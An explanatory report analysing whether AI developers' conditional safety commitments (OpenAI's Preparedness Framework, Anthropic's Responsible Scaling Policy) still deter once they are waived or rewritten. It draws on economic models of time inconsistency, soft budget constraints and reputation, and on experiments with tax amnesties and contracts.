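# Do conditional AI safety commitments still deter after they are waived or reset?

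## What a conditional safety commitment is, and what it is meant to deter

A conditional safety commitment, often called an if-then commitment, is a promise by an AI developer that takes effect only if one of its models proves dangerous enough. If a model can do X, the developer holds back until safeguards Y are in place. X might be the ability to walk a novice through making a biological weapon. Y might be filters that block that help, plus security good enough to stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Holding back may mean delaying a release, stopping internal use or halting training. The word "pause" covers all of these, so it matters which one a developer has promised. Developers publish these commitments in safety frameworks, of which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best known.

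Developers have since loosened or dropped several of these promises. Do the remaining ones still affect how a developer behaves if people expect it to waive or rewrite them?

### The parts of one commitment

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical.

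The trigger is the condition that puts the promised consequence into effect. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if, with tools and no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

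Both triggers describe what a model could do in the world, which is hard to test directly. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests as proxies and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. If doubt remains, it can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by hired experts. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI then decides by "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not on the scores alone.

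For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before any external release. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before using it internally at large scale. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards would look like, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so this rule, the harshest in the framework, could change before it ever applied.

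An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed the line and whether the safeguards are good enough. That person also appoints the panel, may accept any remaining risk, and may act without the panel. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Amendments to the rule follow the same process.

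### Where the form came from

This type of commitment dates from the autumn of 2023. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and soon afterwards became the nonprofit METR, had been consulting with developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published its policy first, on 19 September, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the general proposal, followed a week later. Under the proposal, a developer would state which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections it would need, and how it would test for warning signs. It would also state whether it was prepared to pause if protections lagged, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its commitments.

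Version 1.0 of the policy, from Anthropic (2023), sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level had its own security and release requirements. Anthropic committed to pausing scaling, delaying new releases, or both, whenever it could build stronger models sooner than it could meet the requirements for them. The policy defined only the current level and the next one, and Anthropic promised to define each further level before training models at the level just below it.

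Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies announced that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in 2025. They committed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they mitigated it. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, explained the form to a wider audience that September in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His worked example shows how specific a trigger can be. It imagines a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The trigger is met if the model's advice could give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophic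 weapon. A developer that could not protect such a model should not deploy it or even store it. Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggested a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when a model comes near the threshold.

METR later compared twelve published frameworks. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

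### How a promised consequence can fail to arrive

Suppose a developer has promised that if a model scores above 60 on a test of how much it can help with dangerous virology, the developer will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to break its filters.

A *waiver* is a decision not to apply the consequence to a model that has met the trigger, while leaving the rule unchanged. For example, a new model scores 70, and the chief executive releases it before the testers have finished, as a one-time exception.

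A *reset* is a change to the rule itself. For example, the developer might raise the line from 60 to 80, replace "will not release" with "will consider delaying release", or delete the passage.

An *escape clause* is a term in the original commitment that states when the developer may set the rest aside. In the example, the commitment might have allowed a release if a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker filters. A rival then releases such a model, and the developer invokes the clause.

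Real frameworks contain clauses that let a developer relax its commitments because of its rivals, but their conditions differ. Karnofsky's sample wording would let a developer stop complying if someone outside the commitment came close to building more capable models. METR's is stricter. The developer must first have exhausted other ways to address the danger from rivals, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's first policy took the opposite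 approach on a related point. It measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, on the ground that a rival's dangerous model did not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

There is a fourth possibility. The model scores 61 on one run and 58 on the next, and the developer concludes that it has not clearly passed 60. The release goes ahead without anyone breaking the rule, changing it or invoking an exception. The developer may be right about the score, but an outsider has almost no way to tell an honest reading from a convenient one, and the more the developer would lose by passing the threshold, the stronger the incentive to choose the convenient reading. Karnofsky, who moved to Anthropic in 2025 to work on its policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities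 in question, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Doubt can also lead a developer to be more cautious. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, reported that it had put the safeguards in place even where it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

### The deterrent effect

Deterrence usually involves one party threatening another. In a conditional commitment, the developer threatens itself with a delay if it reaches the trigger unprepared. The deterrent effect is how expecting that delay changes the developer's conduct before any model meets the trigger.

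It helps to write this down. Let *p* be the probability, in the developer's own estimate, that it would really hold back if a model met the trigger while the safeguards were unfinished. Let *a(p)* be the effort it puts into safeguards beforehand, in money, staff or months. The deterrent effect is then

*a(p) − a(0)*

that is, the effort the developer actually makes, less the effort the same developer would make if it were certain that the delay would never come.

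Under this definition, keeping a promise does not prove deterrence. If a developer would have built the same filters anyway, because customers or a law required them, the commitment had zero deterrent effect. Holding back at the trigger does not count as deterrence either, because a developer that has to hold back has failed to prepare in time. Holding back may, however, raise *p* for the next threshold. Waivers and resets matter because they lower *p*, but how far *a* falls as a result is disputed.

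The threat of a costly delay could also affect more than a developer's effort on safeguards. The developer might slow its work on capabilities, but it might equally test less thoroughly or interpret ambiguous scores in its own favour. If it did either of the latter, a more credible threat would make the public record less reliable.

### Preparing, holding back and leading others

Commitments of this kind may do three separate jobs, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

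Conditional commitments may make a company prepare its safeguards early. Insiders call such a commitment a forcing function because it makes the company finish work it would otherwise postpone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both linked their frameworks to planning, and the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for the next safety level. This is Anthropic's own account, but the conduct it describes fits the definition above.

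Conditional safety commitments may also make a company hold back when it is unprepared. Holding back is the consequence the commitment sets, and it becomes visible only if the company has failed to prepare.

Conditional commitments may also lead rivals or governments to act. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy its policy and the copies would become industry standards or law. METR likewise saw voluntary policies as practice for later regulation, and expected that they would not contain the risks by themselves. This could succeed even if the original promise had no effect on the company that made it, because a legislature can adopt a rule that the company never followed.

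The people who designed these policies have disagreed about how much pausing was meant to matter. METR's 2023 proposal made readiness to pause one of its five components and included the possibility of an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities, but noted that METR's own staff held varying views on pausing. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 forum post by Evan Hubinger, argued for the policies as the concrete proposal that advocates of a pause lacked. In 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal and that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone. He granted that readers could easily have taken Anthropic's policy for a promise to do that, and that the company was responsible for the impression.

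Some readers had understood Anthropic's policy as binding. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. A participant in the same discussion objected that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky pointed to the escape clauses in his earlier writing. There is some support for each side in the texts. The central sentence of Anthropic's 2023 policy commits the company to a pause with no exception for competitors, but the same document includes a formal process for changing the safety levels.

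Whatever the designers wanted, the threat of a pause can still influence people who hope it never happens. Anthropic wrote in the announcement of its first policy that the policy implicitly required a temporary halt to training if safety work fell behind, so solving the safety problems was the way "to unlock further scaling". On that account, the prospect of a pause drives the preparation, and a company that expects to waive the pause loses its reason to hurry. Karnofsky remembers a different mechanism. He writes that the policies never needed to be ironclad, because a company would work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had published. Embarrassment is one part of the *override cost*, which is whatever a party loses by waiving or resetting its own promise, including money, trust and staff. If companies prepare mainly to avoid the override cost, they could keep preparing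 despite considerable doubt that a pause would happen.

Few cases can help tell the two mechanisms apart, because people must have expected a waiver or a rewrite and somebody must have recorded what the developer did beforehand. Developers have declared few thresholds reached, and when a threshold is years away, there is no sign of whether anyone is preparing for it because of the promise. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies also change the rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A company that writes the rule, judges its own model against it and can amend it before the next test may never need to break a promise, and its record of compliance will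 look the same whether or not the promise changed its conduct.

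## Theory: when an expected waiver removes the incentive to prepare

A company has less reason to prepare when it expects a waiver. The size of this effect depends on how likely its staff think the waiver is and on the losses it would bring. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, in settings from flood control to monetary policy.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers were invented for this report. An AI company has promised not to release any model that could help someone build a biological weapon until its filters and security meet a stated standard. The staff who run the launch schedule must decide a year ahead whether to build those safeguards, which would cost *c* = 40, say in millions of dollars. If a model could help build such a weapon and the safeguards are unfinished, the company's leaders can either pause the release, which costs *P* = 100 in lost sales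 and time, or waive the promise, which does damage worth *k* = 10 through criticism and lost trust. Staff expect a waiver with probability *w*.

The expected cost of being unprepared is (1 − *w*)*P* + *wk*, so preparing pays if

*c* < (1 − *w*)*P* + *wk*

If staff are sure that the leaders will enforce the pause, being unprepared costs 100 and they build the safeguards. If they think a waiver is as likely as not, it costs 55 and they still build them. They stop when *w* rises above

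*w\** = (*P* − *c*)/(*P* − *k*) = 60/90 = 0.67

So staff can expect a waiver almost two times out of three and still find it worthwhile to prepare.

If the loss from a waiver rises from 10 to 50, staff do better to prepare even when they are certain of a waiver, because they would lose 50 by being unprepared but spend only 40 on safeguards. The same holds whenever *k* is larger than *c*. The size of the loss can therefore matter more than how often waivers are granted, which fits Karnofsky's point about embarrassment.

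Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, modeled central banking using a quantity like *w*. Their central bank makes the best plan it can, is tempted to abandon it, and does so with a fixed probability that the public knows. They use that probability to measure how little credibility the bank has. Fixing the probability keeps the mathematics simple, but real leaders waive commitments when a waiver looks better than the alternative, rather than at random.

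### Why sincere leaders waive

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government may abandon a plan it adopted in good faith. In one example, it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain. If people knew that the government would never protect houses there, they would live somewhere else. But once the houses are built, dams and levees are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build there anyway. Patents create a similar temptation, because once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Few people would seriously propose that, because they can see it would discourage future inventors.

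The general argument needs two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. Because people look ahead, their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: *x*₁ = *X*₁(π₁, π₂). Their second is *x*₂ = *X*₂(*x*₁, π₁, π₂). Everyone agrees on an objective *S*, which depends on all four. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is in the past, and a government that does its best from there picks the π₂ for which

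(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂π₂) + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan made at the start has one more term on the left-hand side:

(∂*X*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The policy people expect later affects what they do now. Unless that effect happens to be zero, the best plan differs from the best later choice. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later policymakers will choose in the same way. The consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan because it does not account for the effect of expected policy on earlier decisions. This can happen even if people cannot predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the government responds to circumstances.

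The AI company has the same problem if its leaders, unlike its launch staff, also count the danger of a release without safeguards. Suppose they put that danger at 60. A year ahead, they prefer building the safeguards, a loss of 40, to releasing under a waiver, a loss of 70 (10 for the waiver and 60 for the danger). When the model is ready and the safeguards are not, they choose the waiver at 70 over a pause at 100. Staff who expect this set *w* at 1, put the loss from being unprepared at 10, and build nothing. The leaders end up releasing under a waiver, which they had ranked below preparation, although their values never changed.

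Kydland and Prescott wrote that the case for rules does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. Anthropic has done nearly the opposite, issuing nine versions of its safety policy in under three years. A two-year wait would have made it much harder for Anthropic to use those changes to avoid a threshold it was approaching, but it would also have delayed any changes that corrected mistakes.

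### Rescues that make sense afterwards

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, found a related problem in lending. A bank cannot tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends. A good project needs one unit of money and finishes in one period, while a poor project needs a second unit and a second period. If a finished poor project returns 1.5, no bank would knowingly spend 2 on it. But a bank that has already spent the first unit will spend the second, because finishing the project reduces its loss from 1 to 0.5. An entrepreneur with a poor project would lose if it were cancelled but gain if it were completed, so she asks for the loan because she expects the bank to fund the second period.

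The economist János Kornai had called a similar pattern in socialist economies the "soft budget constraint": firms expected the state to cover their losses. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that it could arise without political pressure, simply because the rescue is profitable once the first money is gone. In their model, this happens when a poor project needs two rounds of funding of 1 each and returns more than 1 but less than 2 when finished. AI developers have also spent heavily on training a model by the time it meets the trigger, so a release that would have looked like a bad plan a year earlier can look like a good way to recover some value.

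In the main model, project quality is fixed, so the threat of cancellation screens out poor projects but does not make anyone work harder. The paper also sketches a variant in which entrepreneurs can finish on time if they put in effort that the bank cannot see. Dewatripont and Maskin expected this variant to give similar results. It is closer to the AI case, in which staff decide how hard to work on safeguards.

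Their remedy is to spread the money among several lenders. If the first bank has only one unit, the entrepreneur must get the second unit from another bank. The first bank then has to share the proceeds, so it monitors the project less, which lowers the project's value. If that value falls below 1, nobody refinances the project, and an entrepreneur with a poor project does not apply. They also cite a simpler idea from the finance literature, that renegotiation is harder when more parties have to agree. For an AI company, this suggests that a waiver is less likely if several independent bodies must consent to it than if a chief executive can grant it alone.

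A more public-spirited lender makes the problem worse, because a bank that also counts the entrepreneur's private benefits has more reason to finish the project. Leaders who think about the patients or scientists their model could help may likewise waive a commitment more readily than leaders who think only about the company's costs. Punishing the entrepreneur is not an easy substitute for cancelling the project. Dewatripont and Maskin note that the threat of jail may not be credible if the bank needs the entrepreneur to complete the project. Similarly, a company that is late with its filters needs the same staff to finish them.

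Hard budgets also have a drawback, because lenders that cannot refinance poor projects also turn away good ones that take a long time to pay off. Similarly, a pause that nobody can waive would hold back a model whose test result turned out to be a false alarm.

### Setting a price on the override

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of monetary policy allows for exceptions but attaches a penalty to them. A government wants low inflation, but it also wants the central bank to help during severe economic shocks. It appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the power to override that person at a fixed penalty to itself. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of overriding, so the central banker can ignore political pressure. When a shock is large enough that the government would override, the central banker anticipates this and responds to the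 shock first.

The AI company's leaders behave similarly if they waive whenever *k* plus the danger of 60 is less than the cost of the pause. They waive any pause that costs more than 70 when *k* = 10, but only those that cost more than 110 when *k* = 50. With the higher *k*, they keep the pause that costs 100 but still waive in an extreme case. The higher *k* also makes staff prepare, both because waivers become rarer and because each one hurts more.

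Mihov and Sibert (2002) pointed out in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* that Lohmann's strongest results require a government that can choose both the central banker's preferences and the exact cost of an override. The public must also believe that the government will step in during a crisis and stay out at other times. New Zealand and the United Kingdom both have override provisions. The British one applies in "extreme economic circumstances", but people can easily disagree about what that means, so an opportunistic government could use the provision in less extreme circumstances.

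Someone also has to be willing to impose the penalty. Mihov and Sibert cite an earlier objection that a government's promise to punish its central bank only moves the problem to the government, which may not want to carry out the punishment. A company board that is supposed to discipline its chief executive has the same weakness if the board would also lose from the delay.

### What people learn from a waiver

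So far we have assumed that staff know *w*, but in practice they have to infer it from what the leaders do. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, modelled this kind of learning with a chain store that faces possible competitors one at a time. If a competitor enters, the store can start a price war, which costs it 1, or give way, which costs it nothing. It earns more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

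The game theorist Reinhard Selten had shown that the store's threat fails if everyone knows these payoffs. At the last stage there are no future competitors to scare off, so the store gives way. The second-to-last competitor can work this out and enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every competitor before it. Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store prefers price wars. In their version, even an ordinary store has reason to fight early, because each fight leaves later competitors unsure which kind of store they face.

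In their solution, a competitor with *n* stages left, counting its own, stays out if the probability that the store is tough exceeds *b*ⁿ, where *b* is the competitor's gain from entering unopposed. If *b* = 1/2 and the initial probability is 1/10, nobody enters until three stages remain, however long the series is, because 1/10 is larger than (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 but smaller than (1/2)³ = 1/8. If the store retreats even once, it loses its reputation for toughness, because a tough store would never retreat.

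AI companies call for a milder version, because even a conscientious leader might sometimes have good reason to waive. Suppose leaders are either strict, and waive 20% of the time, or lax, and waive 90% of the time. Staff start out 70% confident that theirs are strict. They therefore expect a waiver with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Then a model reaches the threshold months earlier than anyone had planned, and the leaders waive the pause. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are strict falls to 0.14/0.41, or 0.34. Repeating the calculation gives these results, with *k* back at 10:

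| What staff have seen | Probability that leaders are strict | Expected *w* | Expected cost of being unprepared | Does preparing at 40 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.41 | 63 | Yes |
| One waiver | 0.34 | 0.66 | 40.5 | Barely |
| Two waivers | 0.10 | 0.83 | 25.5 | No |
| Two waivers, then an enforced pause | 0.48 | 0.56 | 49 | Yes |

Staff keep preparing after the first waiver but stop after the second. After the first, they have barely enough reason to continue, and staff who had started out 65% confident in their leaders would have stopped then. An enforced pause raises staff's confidence a lot, because lax leaders so rarely enforce one. But leaders can enforce a pause only when the safeguards are late, so staff at a company that is always ready on time learn little about what its leaders would do otherwise.

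Reputation may also be weakest when people most need it. Kreps and Wilson found that it fails in the last few rounds, when the store has little left to gain from protecting it. Leaders who believed that their next model would settle the competition for good would be in a similar position. In Mihov and Sibert's model, policymakers who secretly favour inflation imitate tough ones when the economic shock is small, but tend to stop when it is large. By the same logic, a company that delays a minor release by two weeks has shown little about whether it would halt its most important training run.

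### Excused waivers and unnoticed resets

A waiver does less damage if everyone can see that strict leaders would have granted it too. Suppose an independent body confirms a good reason to go ahead, such as a fault in the test, in 15% of cases, and both strict and lax leaders then grant a waiver. Strict leaders waive in another 5% of cases without such a reason, and lax leaders in another 75%, so the totals stay at 20% and 90%.

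When an independent check confirms the reason for a waiver, staff no longer learn anything about their leaders from it. Their confidence that the leaders are strict stays at 70%, *w* stays at 0.41, and preparation continues. A waiver without a confirmed reason now does much more damage than before. It cuts that confidence to 13% and raises *w* to 0.81, so preparation stops after a single case. The check must be truly independent, because lax leaders would supply a reason of their own.

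If outsiders do not notice that a company has raised its threshold, it faces little criticism and loses no trust, so the reset works like a waiver with *k* close to zero. With *k* = 0, staff stop preparing when *w* passes 0.60 instead of 0.67, so in the example they would stop after the first waiver. Even a large penalty offers little protection if it depends on someone noticing the change, since an override penalty of 50 with a one-in-ten chance of discovery is an expected penalty of 5. Staff know about the change and adjust, while the public still trusts a promise that no longer affects anyone's work.

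### The incentive not to find the threshold

Making the pause more painful may not solve this problem. A larger *P* gives staff more reason to prepare, but it also gives the company more reason to conclude that a model has not met the trigger. The formula leaves out this second effect because it assumes that everyone agrees when the trigger has been met.

Let *h* be the cost of reaching that conclusion when it is wrong, including the effort of arguing for a generous reading of the tests and the chance of later exposure. An unprepared company can choose between facing the consequence and bearing *h*. It gains from preparing only if *c* is less than both *h* and (1 − *w*)*P* + *wk*. If *h* is 30, the company will not spend 40 on safeguards, whether the pause costs 100 or 10,000. Once the penalty is large enough, raising it further only makes the company want a convenient result more. This incentive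 fits the pressure that Karnofsky described.

An expected waiver can make a company report its test results more honestly. Suppose *h*, the cost of fudging a result, is 55. Before any waiver, facing the consequence costs an unprepared company 63 on average, so it would rather fudge the result. After one waiver, that cost falls to 40.5, so the company would rather admit that the model has met the trigger. A company with a forgiving rule might therefore report accurately that a model has met a threshold and still do little about it.

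Bringing in more parties can also backfire. In one version of Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the first bank and the entrepreneur can both gain by hiding evidence that a project paid off, because the second bank then cannot claim its share. If an AI company needed an outsider's permission for a waiver, its leaders and staff would share an interest in telling the outsider that their AI model had not met the trigger.

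The state of testing keeps *h* low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A company can therefore run weak tests, find nothing, and claim only that. One developer tries to partly address this in its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by committing to halt further model development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its dangerous-capability tests are ready. This discourages a developer from having no tests, but it could still write easy ones.

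### When rivals keep going

A pause costs a company more if its competitors carry on, because it falls behind and loses customers as well as some months of sales. Suppose this doubles *P* to 200. If *w* stayed at 0.41, staff would have even more reason to prepare. But leaders also have more reason to grant a waiver, and staff know it. If staff now put the chance of a waiver at 0.9, the expected cost of being unprepared drops from 63 to 29, and they stop preparing even though *P* has doubled.

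One response is an escape clause for competition, which lets the company proceed only in cases where its leaders would probably have waived the commitment anyway. This makes the promise easier to believe in other cases. If outsiders can check that the condition was met, they also learn little from the clause's use about whether the leaders are lax. But staff may come to count on the clause. Suppose they expect it to apply with probability *r*, without penalty to the company, and otherwise put *w* at 0.2. Preparing is then worthwhile if 40 < (1 − *r*) × 82, which fails once *r* passes about 0.51, so a clause that staff expect to apply half the time removes nearly all of the incentive to prepare. The problem that Mihov and Sibert raised about extreme circumstances also applies here, because companies may disagree about whether a rival's model is comparable.

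Mutual commitments lower the cost of pausing. If every leading company pauses under the same conditions, each loses some sales but keeps its position, and *P* might fall to 60. The leaders from the earlier example would enforce a pause that costs 60, because a waiver still costs them 70. With *w* at 0.2, being unprepared costs 50, so staff build the safeguards. The milder pause has more effect than the one that costs 200 because people expect the leaders to enforce it.

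The companies still have to trust one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the same problem for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its illustrative baseline, each country does better if both hold back (a payoff of 2.5) than if both race (1.0), but better still if it races while the other holds back (3.2). A country can try to deter cheating by threatening to restart development if the other side cheats, but the threat is credible only if racing would be better for it than waiting alone. The values that the model places on the technology are not based on evidence, so the figures illustrate the incentives but cannot predict what any government would do.

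Faster safety research may not remove the temptation to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from a pause to full racing, while safety research advances at a constant rate below the firms' top speed. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the risk rises in proportion to that lead, both firms racing is still an equilibrium, even when safety research advances at almost the firms' top speed.

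### Where the models fit AI companies badly

The government in the flood-plain example cannot stop people from building unless it passes a law, and the bank cannot see how hard an entrepreneur works. An expected waiver matters less in an AI company, where leaders can tell staff to build the filters, budget for the work and check on progress. It matters more if leaders cannot judge the work or would rather spend the money on something else. Many staff also care about safety for its own sake and do not need the threat of a pause.

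The models also assume that everyone can observe whether the trigger has been met. AI thresholds are much less clear. Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for cyber risk but reported important uncertainties about the numbers, and for biological risk they lacked a key set of expert estimates. The consequence can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised one developer for promising to delay or pause "in the worst case" without giving an explicit threshold. Staff cannot sensibly estimate *w* if nobody can say what would count as a waiver.

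In Kydland and Prescott's argument, a government can get a bad outcome even when it knows exactly what its policies do. AI developers, by contrast, are still learning what their models can do and which safeguards work, and some of their rules will turn out to be mistaken. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects capability thresholds and the matching safeguards to change over time, partly because society will adapt to more capable AI. A reset may therefore be a correction. It weakens deterrence only to the extent that people infer the company will also rewrite the next inconvenient rule, and they may infer this even when the company had a good reason for the reset.

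Learning from behaviour takes repeated observations of the same people, but declared thresholds are still few, leaders change, and the next threshold may involve a different danger and far more money. Staff who have seen a company waive one cyber threshold might reasonably learn little about whether it would waive a biological weapons threshold. Outsiders also do not know what a company expects to lose from a waiver, and the company itself may not know what it will lose until it has granted one.

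## Controlled experiments on forgiven violations, revised agreements and broken threats

Theory can show that an expected waiver weakens the incentive to prepare, but not how strongly people react when someone waives a rule, rewrites an agreement or backs down from a threat. Economists and political scientists have measured those reactions in experiments with taxes, simple trades and hypothetical military crises.

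### Forgiving tax evasion

A tax amnesty lets people who have evaded tax pay what they owe with a reduced penalty or none. The law stays the same, so an amnesty works like a waiver, and repeated amnesties offer a test of repeated forgiveness.

*Experimental evidence on taxpayer compliance* describes the usual laboratory method. Researchers give university students an income and ask how much they want to declare. They repeat this over several rounds and can vary the tax rate, the chance of an audit and the fine for evasion.

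*Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) used experiments to study the long-run effects of tax amnesties. Compliance was higher after an amnesty combined with stricter enforcement than after stricter enforcement alone, so forgiving past evasion did no lasting harm when enforcement also became tougher, and it may have helped. An AI company would come close to this case if it released a model before the safeguards were ready but also gave an independent committee a veto over the next waiver. The comparison does not settle what an amnesty does without stricter enforcement, so it offers little reassurance to a company that grants a waiver and changes nothing else.

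People may also change their behaviour before an amnesty arrives. In the model in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991), people report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely, just as they prepare less when they expect a waiver. Alm and Beck (1990), in *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, concluded that compliance can fall if taxpayers expect another amnesty with lax enforcement, but can rise if they expect the next one to bring tougher enforcement than they face now. The effect of an expected waiver therefore depends on what people think will follow it, as well as how likely they think it is.

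Evidence from real tax amnesties suggests that a single one does little damage. In *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, Alm and Beck (1993) tracked tax collections before and after Colorado's 1985 amnesty and concluded that a typical amnesty is unlikely to raise much new revenue or undermine voluntary compliance. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service warns in *Analysis of Tax Settlement Programs as Amnesties* that broad amnesties can erode voluntary compliance if governments offer them regularly, as many US states do.

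Expectations can also spread between places. A post on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, reports that a US state was more likely to grant a tax amnesty if other states had done so the year before. The researchers think that taxpayers who see amnesties elsewhere come to expect one at home and evade more, which puts pressure on their own state to grant one. States could also be copying each other or running short of money at the same time. If the researchers are right, one AI company's waiver could lead staff at its competitors to expect waivers too and prepare less.

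Alm's later work gives a reason to think that people may keep preparing even when they do not expect much of a penalty. Suppose the tax rate is *t*, the chance of an audit is *p*, and a person caught hiding income must pay *f* times the unpaid tax, including the tax itself. Hiding a dollar saves *t* and costs *pft* on average, so it pays whenever

*pf* < 1

*Explaining Tax Compliance* (Alm, 1996) puts the US audit rate below 1% and the penalty, even for fraud, at 75% of the unpaid tax. For each dollar of tax evaded, a person could therefore expect to pay less than 2 cents in back tax and penalties. Most people still paid most of their taxes most of the time, although an expected payment that small should have made evasion widespread. Alm suggests that many people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and thinks that social norms may matter even more.

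Staff at an AI company might likewise finish safeguards on time because they regard that as normal, professional behaviour, in which case the formula for expected costs would understate how much they prepare. But norms can weaken, and Alm argues that tax evasion becomes socially acceptable once people believe the government is unwilling to punish it. Repeated waivers could then make late safeguards seem normal, as well as making the next pause less likely. Alm's evidence for the role of norms comes mainly from surveys and differences between countries. He acknowledges that people who evade tax may call the system unfair to justify what they have already done.

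Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023) tested several of these explanations in *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, a field experiment with the Dominican Republic's tax authority. They distinguish an amnesty's effects on information, willingness to pay, expectations and deterrence. An amnesty could improve one of these and worsen another, which may help explain why studies of amnesties disagree.

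The effect of forgiveness may also depend on who agrees to it. Alm expects people to comply more when they had a say in a decision, because taking part commits them to it. *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation* (2004) reports experiments on how compliance relates to the chance to vote for or against an amnesty. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, leaves such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate and gives the staff no vote.

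### Rewriting an agreement

Research on trade is closer to a reset, because one side changes the terms. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (*Contracts as Reference Points*, 2011) recruited 328 students in Zurich to play buyers and sellers over 15 rounds. The players were anonymous and the experimenters regrouped them every round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

A product of normal quality was worth 140 points to the buyer, and one of low quality was worth 100. Making the product usually cost the seller 20 points, but in one case out of five it cost 80. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it, but one who wanted to hurt the buyer could do so at a small cost.

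Before either side knew the seller's costs, the buyer chose between two types of contract. One fixed the price, and the other set a minimum and let the buyer choose the final price later, up to 140. An auction among sellers set the fixed price or the minimum. A fixed price was always too low to cover high costs, so if costs turned out to be high under that contract, no trade took place and each side got 10 points.

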